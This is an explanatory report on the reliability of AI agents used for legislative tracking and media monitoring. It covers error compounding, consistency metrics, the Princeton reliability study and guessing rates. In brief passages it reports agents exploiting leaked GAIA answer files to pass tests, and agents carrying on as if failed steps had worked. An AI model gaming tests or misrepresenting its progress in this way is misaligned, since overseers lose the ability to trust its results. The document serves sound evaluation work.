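# AI agents for media monitoring, legislative tracking and internal research: reliability, audit and human review

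## What is a multi-step AI agent, and how does it differ from a chat assistant?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, using other programs and choosing at least some of the steps itself. A chat assistant answers one request and then waits for the next. Much of the work organisations now give to agents is desk research, such as following the news, tracking bills in a parliament, or summarising internal documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agent products, 12 of which were advertised for research and information synthesis.

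### The model, the tool and the loop

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can generate, translate or summarise text. On its own it only turns text into more text, and its knowledge stops at the date its training ended. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main reasons a model alone serves lawyers badly, since regulations keep changing after that date. A model trained last spring has no information about a bill published this morning unless a person or another program supplies the text.

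A tool is a program the model can call, such as a search engine, a database query or an email sender. To call one, the model writes a request in a set format, for instance the name of a search tool and the words to search for. Ordinary software around the model then reads the request, runs the program and adds the result to the text the model receives next. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls this surrounding software the harness.

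Repeating that exchange produces an agent. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes the cycle. The software keeps a running file for each request, which holds the request, the intermediate reasoning and every tool result so far. On each turn, the model receives the file and produces either a final answer or one or more tool requests. The software carries out any tool requests, adds the results to the file and starts the next turn. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer or when the cycle reaches a limit the programmers set, such as a maximum number of turns. One execution of a task from start to finish is called a run.

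The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had earlier collected 211 competing definitions, and usage still varies. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, for example, reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working together over long periods. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without a loop as an agent, even if its makers advertise it as one. They also caution that "planning" here means only that the software produces the sort of output a person would produce when planning.

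### Who chooses the next step

With a single-prompt assistant, the person decides each step. *Flowr* (2026), which covers agents for supermarket supply chains, describes the usual pattern as someone writing a prompt, reading the reply and working out what to do next. A policy officer who pastes a bill into a chat window and asks for a summary has already chosen the bill, the version and the question. She will also decide where the summary goes, and she has the bill open beside it.

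In a fixed pipeline, programmers set the sequence of steps in advance, and a model does some of the steps but doesn't choose their order. Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) built one such system, TeleFlash, described in *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* At 6:00 each morning it collected the previous day's posts from more than 170 channels on the messaging service Telegram and kept those that matched keyword patterns for Finland. An OpenAI model then summarised them, and the software posted the result to the journalists' shared workspace. Although the paper's title uses the word "agents", the model never chose where to look or whether to look further.

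In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang define an agent as a system in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, as opposed to a workflow, in which code written beforehand directs the model. A single product can have modes with very different levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. They place the ordinary chat mode of some assistants at level 1 and the "deep research" mode of the same products between levels 3 and 5. A buyer therefore learns little from a product's label and has to ask whether the user, prewritten code or the model chooses the next step.

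Some tasks are better handled with less autonomy. Schluntz and Zhang recommend fixed pipelines for well-defined tasks because they are predictable, and agents for problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the advice, adding that a pipeline is cheaper and easier to test. People can inspect its intermediate results, and checks between steps can stop an error before it affects later ones.

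### What makes a task defined

A defined task has a stated goal, known sources, a set form of output, a named recipient and a person responsible for the result. "Keep us informed about health policy" is not a defined task, because nobody could say whether an agent had done it. Willison argues for making a person responsible because software, unlike a member of staff, cannot answer for a mistake or learn from it.

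Under the advice above, a task this well defined doesn't always call for a pipeline, because the steps needed to reach a fixed goal can vary. One bill may need a single reading, while another may amend three older laws, and understanding it requires reading all three. Programmers can also combine the designs by fixing the order of the stages and letting the model choose its steps within one of them.

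The three tasks are difficult in different ways. Media monitoring covers a large volume of material from sources that vary in reliability, so most of the work is deciding what to report. Legislative tracking has few sources, all of them official, but the texts change as they pass through a parliament. Liu and colleagues note that legal retrieval has to get the jurisdiction and the date right, since a genuine clause may no longer be in force. Summarising internal documents involves a closed collection of minutes, drafts and case files, often with many near-duplicates. Outsiders cannot see this collection, so they cannot correct it.

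### An invented example: the health charity

In this invented example, a charity that campaigns on prescription charges, air quality and school nursing wants to know each weekday morning which new bills concern those subjects. The four members of its policy team receive a one-page summary with clause numbers, drawn from the parliament's public database. The policy manager is responsible for the result.

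At 7:00 the agent calls a tool that fetches every bill and every revised text published since the last run. It reads the titles and short descriptions, and opens the full text when they don't make clear whether a bill is relevant. One morning it opens a local government bill with a dull title and finds, in clause 41, a duty to measure air pollution outside schools. For each relevant bill, the agent then looks for the previous version and compares the two. It writes the summary and passes it to the email tool. It is an agent because it decides for itself which bills to open and how many earlier texts to fetch, and it can make an error at any step.

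| Step | Error that can enter | How it might happen | What the policy team sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch new bills | Missed item | The database returns results in pages and the agent reads only the first | A shorter email |
| Select the relevant ones | Missed item, or an irrelevant one | The agent rejects the local government bill on its title | Nothing for the missed bill; a false alarm for the irrelevant one |
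| Compare versions | Wrong version | The agent takes the bill as first introduced for the bill as amended in committee | A fluent account of a text that is out of date |
| Write the summary | Misread or invented clause | "The minister may" becomes "the minister must" | A plausible sentence with a clause number |
| Send the email | Wrong recipient | The agent picks the press list, whose name resembles the team's | No email, or a call from a journalist |

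### What changes once the agent does the work

The policy officer using the chat assistant would probably have caught the wrong version, since she had to find the text herself. The reader of the 8:00 email sees one page and none of the steps behind it. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) presents this as a benefit, because users who don't have to watch the intermediate steps can schedule the work for any hour. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues reviewed, 10 showed detailed traces of the agent's actions and another six showed only summarised reasoning. For many of the products sold to businesses, public documents did not show whether customers could monitor individual runs. Without a detailed trace or a stored audit trail, the charity could not find out which version its agent had compared.

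An error in one step also carries into later ones. Suppose the comparison step uses the bill as first introduced. The agent then accurately summarises a clause that the committee has since deleted, and emails the summary to the right people. The email is wrong even though every later step worked. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports this pattern in recorded runs, where an early wrong candidate survives later checks. The paper also describes runs that reach a correct answer on unsupported evidence. A reader who judges only the answer would count those runs as successes, though the same method may well fail next time.

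Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for such faults by breaking the runs of six research agents into single actions and claims. Some of the faults they found would be hard to see in a finished report. An agent may retrieve the decisive document and then not use it, or it may drop a restriction in the request without comment. For example, the charity might ask only for bills that apply in England and receive a Scottish one. Actions built on earlier invented content made up only 0.2 to 1.8 percent of all actions in the five systems that the researchers could score this way, on questions they had picked for difficulty. But a run may contain dozens of actions, and one such action can be enough to spoil the email.

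Small risks add up over several steps. If each of the charity's five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds about 77% of the time. Over 250 working days, about 57 emails would be flawed.

In six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, an agent, once set up, can start when an email arrives or a database changes and finish with no person involved. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents' failures can do more harm than a chatbot's, partly because people have fewer chances to step in. Software developers have some protection, because faulty code tends to fail a test soon after an agent writes it. Reid and colleagues point out that law offers no such quick signal, because only a qualified person can tell that a reading of the law is wrong.

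Omissions are even harder to notice because they leave nothing to check. "No relevant bills today" reads the same whether the parliament published nothing or the database query failed. Fixed pipelines also have this weakness. TeleFlash used a prompt to make the model keep only newsworthy posts, and Maltezos and colleagues concede that nobody could follow how it chose, so it might discard newsworthy posts without anyone noticing. The mistake they did notice in their trial was visible in a report, which treated one person named in two posts as two different people.

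### Precision, recall and faithfulness

Precision is the share of reported items that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the agent reported. A reader can see the irrelevant items in a report but not the relevant ones the agent missed.

In one month, for example, the parliament publishes 200 bills and revised texts, 20 of which bear on the charity's subjects. The agent reports 16 items, of which 12 are relevant. Its precision is 12 out of 16, or 75 percent. Its recall is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, so the charity has missed eight relevant texts. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the agent sorted 94 percent of the texts correctly, since it made only 12 mistakes in 200 (four false alarms and eight misses), but an agent that reported nothing would score 90 percent on that measure.

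The policy team can work out precision by reading the 16 items in its inbox. To work out recall, someone has to read the 184 texts that the agent left out. Reading only a small sample of these is unreliable, because a random 20 would contain none of the eight misses about four times in ten. Improving one measure also tends to worsen the other. An agent told to report anything remotely connected with health will miss less but send the team many more false alarms, so the charity has to decide which kind of error matters more to it.

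Both measures cover which items reach the email, not the accuracy of its content. The usual terms for that are hallucination and faithfulness. Bengio and colleagues define a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. The most serious kind is invented content, such as a clause that appears in no version of the bill. A statement is faithful if it accurately reflects its source. Invented content is unfaithful, and so is the summary that changed "may" to "must", even though the clause it cites exists. Zhan and colleagues also count misattribution, where the cited document does not support the claim, even if another document the agent retrieved does.

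A statement is faithful if it matches its source, but it can still be false. Every clause of the charity's Tuesday email matched a text that the committee had already changed. Someone who checked the email against the version the agent had used would have found nothing wrong.

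## How is the reliability of an agent measured, and how reliable are agents now?

The simplest way to estimate an agent's reliability is to multiply the success rates of its steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p to the power n. At 95 percent per step, the charity's five steps produced a sound email 77 percent of the time. A run of ten steps would succeed 60 percent of the time, and a run of twenty only 36 percent. For a 20-step run to succeed 95 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time.

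### Why multiplying steps can mislead

The formula assumes that a failure at one step does not affect the next. In real runs, an early error often causes errors in later steps, as the wrong version of a bill did for the charity, so faulty steps cluster. Suppose the charity checks every step of many 20-step runs and finds 5 percent faulty. If most of the faulty steps occur on a few mornings, most mornings have none, and far more than 36 percent of the emails are sound. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps fail together on one morning in twenty, 95 percent of the emails are sound.

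Agents can also notice and repair errors, for example by trying another query after a database returns an error message. If the charity's agent repaired half of its faulty steps before they did any harm, the failure rate per step would drop to 2.5 percent, and a 20-step run would succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 36 percent.

The best models now also fail mostly by not recovering when a step goes wrong. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to an application, and ran each task 20 times. A run counted as a success only if the company's database ended in the right state, with no unwanted changes. The researchers sorted the failed runs by their most visible fault. In 80 percent of them, averaged across the models, the agent had not recovered from a tool error, an unmet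 condition or a search that found nothing, and sometimes it had carried on as if the step had worked. The share was 96 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 97 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The category is broad, and the most visible fault isn't always the cause. Still, the charity's agent could easily fail in this way. For example, it might search for the previous version of a bill, find nothing because the database files that version under another title, and report an old bill as new.

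*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists how errors compound over long runs as an open question for future research. Until it is answered, figures for single steps are a poor basis for predicting whole runs. It is safer to run the whole task many times and count how often it succeeds.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common measures of an agent's reliability are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where a programmer can generate ten versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where each customer gets one run. The paper's test, also called τ-bench, puts an agent in a conversation with a simulated customer and checks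 whether the agent makes the right changes to a shop's or airline's database.

Both measures can be estimated from the same set of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, and C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the final score is the average over all tasks. Take an agent that succeeds in 4 runs out of 5. There are 10 ways to pick two of those runs, and in 6 of them both runs succeed, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. The same five runs make the agent look perfect or mediocre, depending on the measure.

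In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks in a single run and about 25 percent in every one of eight runs. Models have become much better since, but the gap between single-run and repeated success remains. The table shows results from Li and colleagues' office tasks and from the financial audit tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026).

| Tasks | Model | Success in a single run | Success in every run |
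|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Audit, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Audit, 8 runs | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Audit, 8 runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |
| Office, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 48% |
| Office, 20 runs | Kimi K3 | 57% | 18% |
| Office, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 52% | 11% |

On the audit tasks, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same accuracy but very different reliability. Gemini tends to pass the same tasks each time, while the tasks Kimi passes vary from run to run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) explains that pass^k, the chance of passing all k runs, equals the single-run success rate p raised to the power k only when the runs are independent and all have the same chance of success. If that held across the audit tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 would have passed all eight runs on about 5 percent of them. It did so on 44 percent, because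 its failures are concentrated on the tasks that are hard for it.

A buyer also can't assume that the model that is more consistent on one kind of task will be more consistent on another. Claude Opus 5.5 was far more consistent than GPT-6 Astra when the audit tasks were repeated, but *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, found the reverse. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, against 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. On these programming tasks, Claude would be the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, but GPT-6 Astra would be better for someone who needs the only attempt to be right. The charity needs its only attempt to be right, because it gets one email a day and has no answer key with which to pick the best of five.

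Repeated runs can still help the charity by exposing omissions. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, running each model three times on each procedure. In 31 percent of model-procedure pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. When a model omitted a required step in a failed run, it carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs 44 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, and more than half the time for ten of the twelve. Many omissions therefore come from variation between runs rather than inability. If the charity's agent missed a given bill at random one time in five, two independent runs would both miss it one time in 25. A second run would not help with a bill that the agent rejects every time.

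### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and defined four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
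| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same types of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether the runs cost about the same in money, time and calls to tools |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
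| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when the same instruction comes in other words, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success carries higher stated confidence than a failure |
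| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of the set rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose the charity's agent gives each of 100 emails a confidence of 80 percent, and 80 turn out to be sound. Its calibration is perfect, but the policy manager can't use the figure to decide which emails to check. Another agent might give the sound emails 60 percent and the faulty ones 40 percent. Its calibration is poor, since the true rates are 100 and 0 percent, but its discrimination is perfect, so she can use its figures to find every faulty email.

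The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that requires web searches, work with files and reasoning over several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit by other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key.

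Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in its output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge whether the agent had broken any rules and how badly.

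Outcome consistency is calculated from repeated runs of each task. If p is the share of runs that succeeded, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs has a p of 0.8, so the task scores 0.6², or 0.36. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, while a task with three successes and two failures scores 0.04.

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, which can seem harsh, so average scores need some interpretation. An agent would average about 0.87 if all five runs had the same outcome on 80 percent of the tasks and one run in five differed on the rest. Five runs is also a small sample. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each run would average about 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

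### What has improved

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench, whose tasks are tightly structured, and barely visible on GAIA. That is discouraging for desk research, because searching the open web is more like the tasks in GAIA than the customer-service tasks in τ-bench.

Calibration clearly improved, most of all in the Claude models, but the agents as a group were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Recent models also broke the rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations in the airline tasks.

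Outcome consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more routes to a solution. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed the same, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Those models are better at estimating how often they fail than at identifying which tasks they failed.

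In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when tools failed or formats changed, yet several lost accuracy on GAIA when the researchers reworded the instruction. In an open-ended task, a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a different search, which changes every later step. The charity should therefore treat a change to the wording of its instructions as a change to the agent, and test again. The good result for tool failures seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found. One likely explanation is that trying again fixes a temporary fault, whereas after a search that finds nothing, the agent has to work out what went wrong.

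In late November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* listed 15 agents with overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 17 to 80 percent. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers leave out safety because an average would hide a rare but severe failure. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 and calibration from 0.36 to 0.93. Discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and the most accurate agent tied for the lowest discrimination score.

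The newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It did not yet cover the GPT-6 models, Gemini 4 or the Claude models from Opus 4.8 onwards, so its findings on trends stop in mid-2026. The audit and programming results above include later models and still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time, but they don't measure calibration or robustness.

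### Two corrections

The scores have changed since the preprint because the researchers corrected a mistake in the consistency formula that four readers had pointed out. The old formula divided a variance estimate meant for small samples by the largest variance possible at the agent's success rate on the task. With pass-or-fail results, that ratio exceeds 1 whenever some runs pass and others fail. The formula then gave a negative number, which the software rounded up to zero. An agent that succeeded in 4 runs of 5 scored 0 on that task instead of 0.36.

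Figures from the old formula still circulate. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, gave a range of 30 to 75 percent for outcome consistency. The corrected range is higher partly because the list of models has changed, but the correction alone could only raise a score.

The researchers also found three leaks that could lead agents to the GAIA answers. Each task's file contained its answer and was in a folder the agent could open. Some folder names revealed that the task came from GAIA. The answers were also on public websites, and many agents went straight to them. The researchers closed all three leaks and fixed their own errors that had made agents fail, including a missing component that agents needed to open spreadsheets. Leaks are also a problem for anyone who tests an agent on past work. If the charity tests its agent on last year's bills, it should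 make sure the agent can't find the team's summaries of them.

### Objections to the scores

An agent that is wrong every time counts as perfectly consistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type in all three attempts, which would give it a score of 1 under the Princeton formula. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on only 17 percent of tasks but has the fifth-best outcome consistency of the 15. Rabanser and colleagues reply that a fixed set of failures is easier to find and fix than a set that changes with every run. That is true for a developer who has an answer key, but for the charity a consistent omission may be worse than a random one. An agent that rejects the same bill every morning will never report it, while one that errs at random may report it on another day. Consistency is useful only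 alongside accuracy, so a buyer should ask for both.

The findings also depend heavily on two tests. An outside reviewer of the preprint, writing on the research review site PREreview, noted that both are general-purpose tests and that fields such as law and health have stricter requirements. The reviewer also questioned the equal weights in the overall score, the reliance on confidence that the agents report themselves, and the use of one AI model to judge the harm done by another. The researchers concede most of this, and add that they tried only one set of surrounding software for each test. They defend asking the agents for their confidence by arguing that ordinary users of commercial models have no other method. Neither test involves bills, news or an organisation's own files, so the scores are better evidence of the general direction than of how any product the charity might buy would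 perform.

Agents can fail less often than before even when their reliability scores rise slowly, because the researchers designed the reliability metrics so that greater accuracy would not raise them automatically. On the tracker, one agent has an accuracy of 50 percent and a reliability score of 0.80, and another has 80 percent and 0.85. The second agent's reliability score is only slightly higher, but it fails on 20 tasks in 100 instead of 50.

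The most serious objection to measuring reliability separately is that accuracy may soon make it unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also consistent and has no failures to predict. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of perfect agents, but think current agents are too far from perfect for it to matter. In their post they estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes work would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate problem, and they don't expect agents built on language models to reach that level. They acknowledge that extending the trend in a straight line would give full reliability within three years, but they reject that projection because they expect going from 90 to 99 percent to be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9.

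That argument is sound for a refund system with a million customers, but it is weaker for an email to four people. At 99 percent, the charity would receive two or three faulty emails a year, which it could probably tolerate even if it couldn't predict them. But none of the models in the table above comes close to 99 percent, even in a single run.

### How often models guess

An agent that lacks a fact can look it up, say that it doesn't know, or answer anyway. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer anyway. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. An updated version from October 2026 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

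Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses. A rate of 50 percent means that half of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers, not that half of all the model's answers were false.

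The rate varies widely among the leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures for the Claude and GPT models come from their highest effort setting.

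A more accurate model has fewer occasions to guess, so the guessing rate has to be read together with accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58 percent of the questions correctly and about 5 percent wrongly, and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it answers about 65 percent correctly and 17 percent wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the list, answers 79 percent correctly and about 12 percent wrongly. Its guessing rate of roughly 57 percent is far higher than Carbon's, but it applies to half as many questions because Fable misses fewer.

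These questions test what a model can recall, whereas an agent with a search tool can look things up. For the charity, the guessing rate matters most when a search fails. If the database query fails, the agent should report the failure. A model with a high guessing rate seems more likely to make up a plausible result instead, although the test doesn't measure that directly.

### Agents with a reviewer and agents that act alone

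How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on whether a person checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews and approves the agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They say coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers look at each suggestion. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. This argument assumes that reviewers catch the errors.

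The charity's agent works partly alone and partly under review. Nobody approves its email before it goes out, but the email changes nothing by itself, and a policy officer can open a reported bill before she acts on a clause. She can't check a bill that the email leaves out, so the agent's recall (the share of relevant bills it finds) has to meet the stricter standard for agents that act alone.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores before an agent works unattended, and that they build tests from their own material. The charity could run the agent on past mornings from the parliament's archive and compare the results with a list compiled by hand. Twenty mornings would be too few, because an agent that fails one morning in ten would still get through all of them without a fault about 12 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the agent fails no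 more than one morning in a hundred, the charity would need about 300 mornings in a row without a fault, and it would have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model.

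## How well do agents monitor the media?

Media monitoring means gathering all relevant media coverage of a topic, company or organisation. *On (Commercial) Benefits of Automatic Text Summarization Systems in the News Domain* (2017) describes how the German firm pressrelations did this before today's language models. The firm filtered articles with search queries, and trained analysts then removed the irrelevant ones by hand. It also did media response analysis, assessing how many people the coverage may have reached and whether its tone was favourable.

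The work divides into seven steps, and only some of them need a language model.

| Step | Best done by | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Collect articles and posts | Ordinary code | Fetching from a list of sources takes no judgement |
| Remove duplicates | Ordinary code that scores similarity | The same pair should get the same answer every time |
| Match to a topic | A language model, sometimes after a keyword filter | A relevant article may not contain the keyword |
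| Classify | A language model | Whether a post describes a raid or a rumour depends on its meaning |
| Group into stories | Ordinary code, with a model to write the headline | Similarity scores work here too |
| Summarise | A language model | The output is new text |
| Alert | Ordinary code | People need a rule they can read and change |

Much of media monitoring was already automated by 2016. *Observing Trends in Automated Multilingual Media Analysis* (2016) describes Europe Media Monitor, a system from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that detected duplicates, recognised names, extracted quotations, estimated tone and sorted articles into more than 1,000 subjects.

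### Articles the agent never collects

No later step can recover an article that the first step missed. The health charity can check whether its agent fetched every bill, because a parliament publishes a list of its bills, but there is no complete list of media coverage of school nursing to check against.

Vendors still advertise completeness. Agility PR's *Media monitoring software with agentic reporting* promises "Complete coverage, zero blind spots" and more than two billion indexed items a year. LexisNexis, which sells access to licensed news, argues that services built on free web pages miss paywalled analysis, regional papers and reporting in languages other than English. Both companies have a product to sell, but the charity could test LexisNexis's claim in an afternoon by picking twenty articles it already knows from local papers and subscription titles and checking how many the service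 holds.

The number of sources is a poor guide to coverage. According to Meduza (2026), a department of Russia's security service, the FSB, drew its media summaries from more than 1,000 sources, yet a single outlet supplied one item in six in the first half of 2025. That may reflect the subject, since the outlet specialises in activism and repression. The FSB also wanted an AI assistant that would combine media monitoring with its closed databases. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that the contractor never delivered a working system.

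### One wire report, forty articles

News agencies sell the same report to many papers. If 40 papers print one agency report about air pollution outside schools, a monitor may count 40 stories. That count suits a client who wants to know how many readers the news reached, but a client who wants to know how many newsrooms looked into the matter needs a count of one. Deleting the copies hides the report's reach, while listing them all fills the summary with repeats and makes a single source look like wide agreement. The charity's agent should therefore group the copies under one entry and record how many there are.

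Removing duplicates is a job for ordinary code. In *Media-to-Insights*, Elneima, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a monitoring system from aiXplain, the company where they work. They first gave the task to an agent, which "failed consistently". They replaced it with code that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

Someone still has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of that decision. New York Times reporters used the agent it describes to search about three million pages that the US Department of Justice released in January 2026. The agent searches documents rather than monitoring news, but the release, like news, was full of repeats. The method gives two pages one score for how alike they read and another for how alike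 they look, adds the two scores and a constant of 1, and divides the total by 3. The newspaper treated pages with a result of 0.92 or more as duplicates, so the two similarity scores had to average at least 0.88. One annotator then labelled a sample of 400 pairs.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.92 (used) | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.92, the method caught most true duplicates, but it flagged about 630,000 pages, of which only about 28 percent were exact copies. Based on the sample, recall could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.00. Nguyen and colleagues defend the threshold because reporters under pressure wanted to see only new material. They add that many of the false matches were informative, such as two copies of a page with different redactions.

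The published example query also risks losing new information, because the agent leaves pages flagged as near-copies out of its results. If the department released a page again with fewer redactions, the new copy might contain the name a reporter was looking for, and this query could drop it. Similarly, if a news agency adds one paragraph on school nursing to its morning report, the two versions are nearly identical by any similarity score. It is safer to group near-copies under the main entry, where a reader can open them, than to delete them.

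### Matching articles to a topic

In the aiXplain system, a user describes an interest in plain language and adds keywords, regions and sources. The system then decides whether each new article is relevant, extracts features such as a summary and the people named, and compiles a daily, weekly or monthly report. The paper calls the components of these three stages agents, although programmers fixed the order of the stages. Four other components are agents in the strict sense because they choose their own steps. They set up and revise users' topics, look for new ones and check the coverage of existing ones. Elneima and colleagues did not evaluate these four quantitatively, so their results provide little evidence about how well such agents perform.

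They did evaluate the matching, using 1,634 expert-labelled article-topic pairs across nine topics. A keyword filter in front of the model cut model calls by about 20 percent. The averages over the nine topics were as follows.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Model only | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Keywords, then model | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Every article the model accepted was relevant, a great improvement on keywords. But the keywords found slightly more of the relevant articles than the model did, and the cheaper combination missed one in five of them.

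When a keyword filter runs before a model, the pipeline loses every relevant article that either one rejects. On one topic the keywords missed a quarter of the relevant articles, the model on its own also missed a quarter, and together they missed half, so the two sets of misses hardly overlapped, if at all. Elneima and colleagues attribute the extra losses to keyword lists that were too narrow for a broad topic, and advise users who must not miss anything to skip the filter. TeleFlash, the Finnish pipeline for Telegram posts, had the same risk. Maltezos and colleagues gave it six patterns for words such as "Finland" and "Finnish" in English, Russian and Ukrainian, so a post that mentioned only Helsinki might never have reached the model.

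The perfect precision should be read with some caution because the company tested its own product on its own data. One topic had only four relevant articles among 96, so missing one would lower its recall by 25 points. Between 4 and 32 percent of the test articles were relevant to their topic. In a live stream of national news, the share for a subject like school nursing would be far smaller, leaving many more chances for false alarms.

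The larger saving came from the second stage. Instead of calling the model once for each of seven features, the system asks for five in one call and two in another, which cuts those calls by 71 percent. Overall tone and commentary still need a call each, so the total falls from roughly nine calls to four. To check whether grouping reduced quality, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the grouped output with the output of separate calls on 100 articles. GPT-4o judged the grouped output at least as good on 97 articles for the summary, 83 for the title, 71 for the names of people and organisations, and 43 for the article's attitude to each of them.

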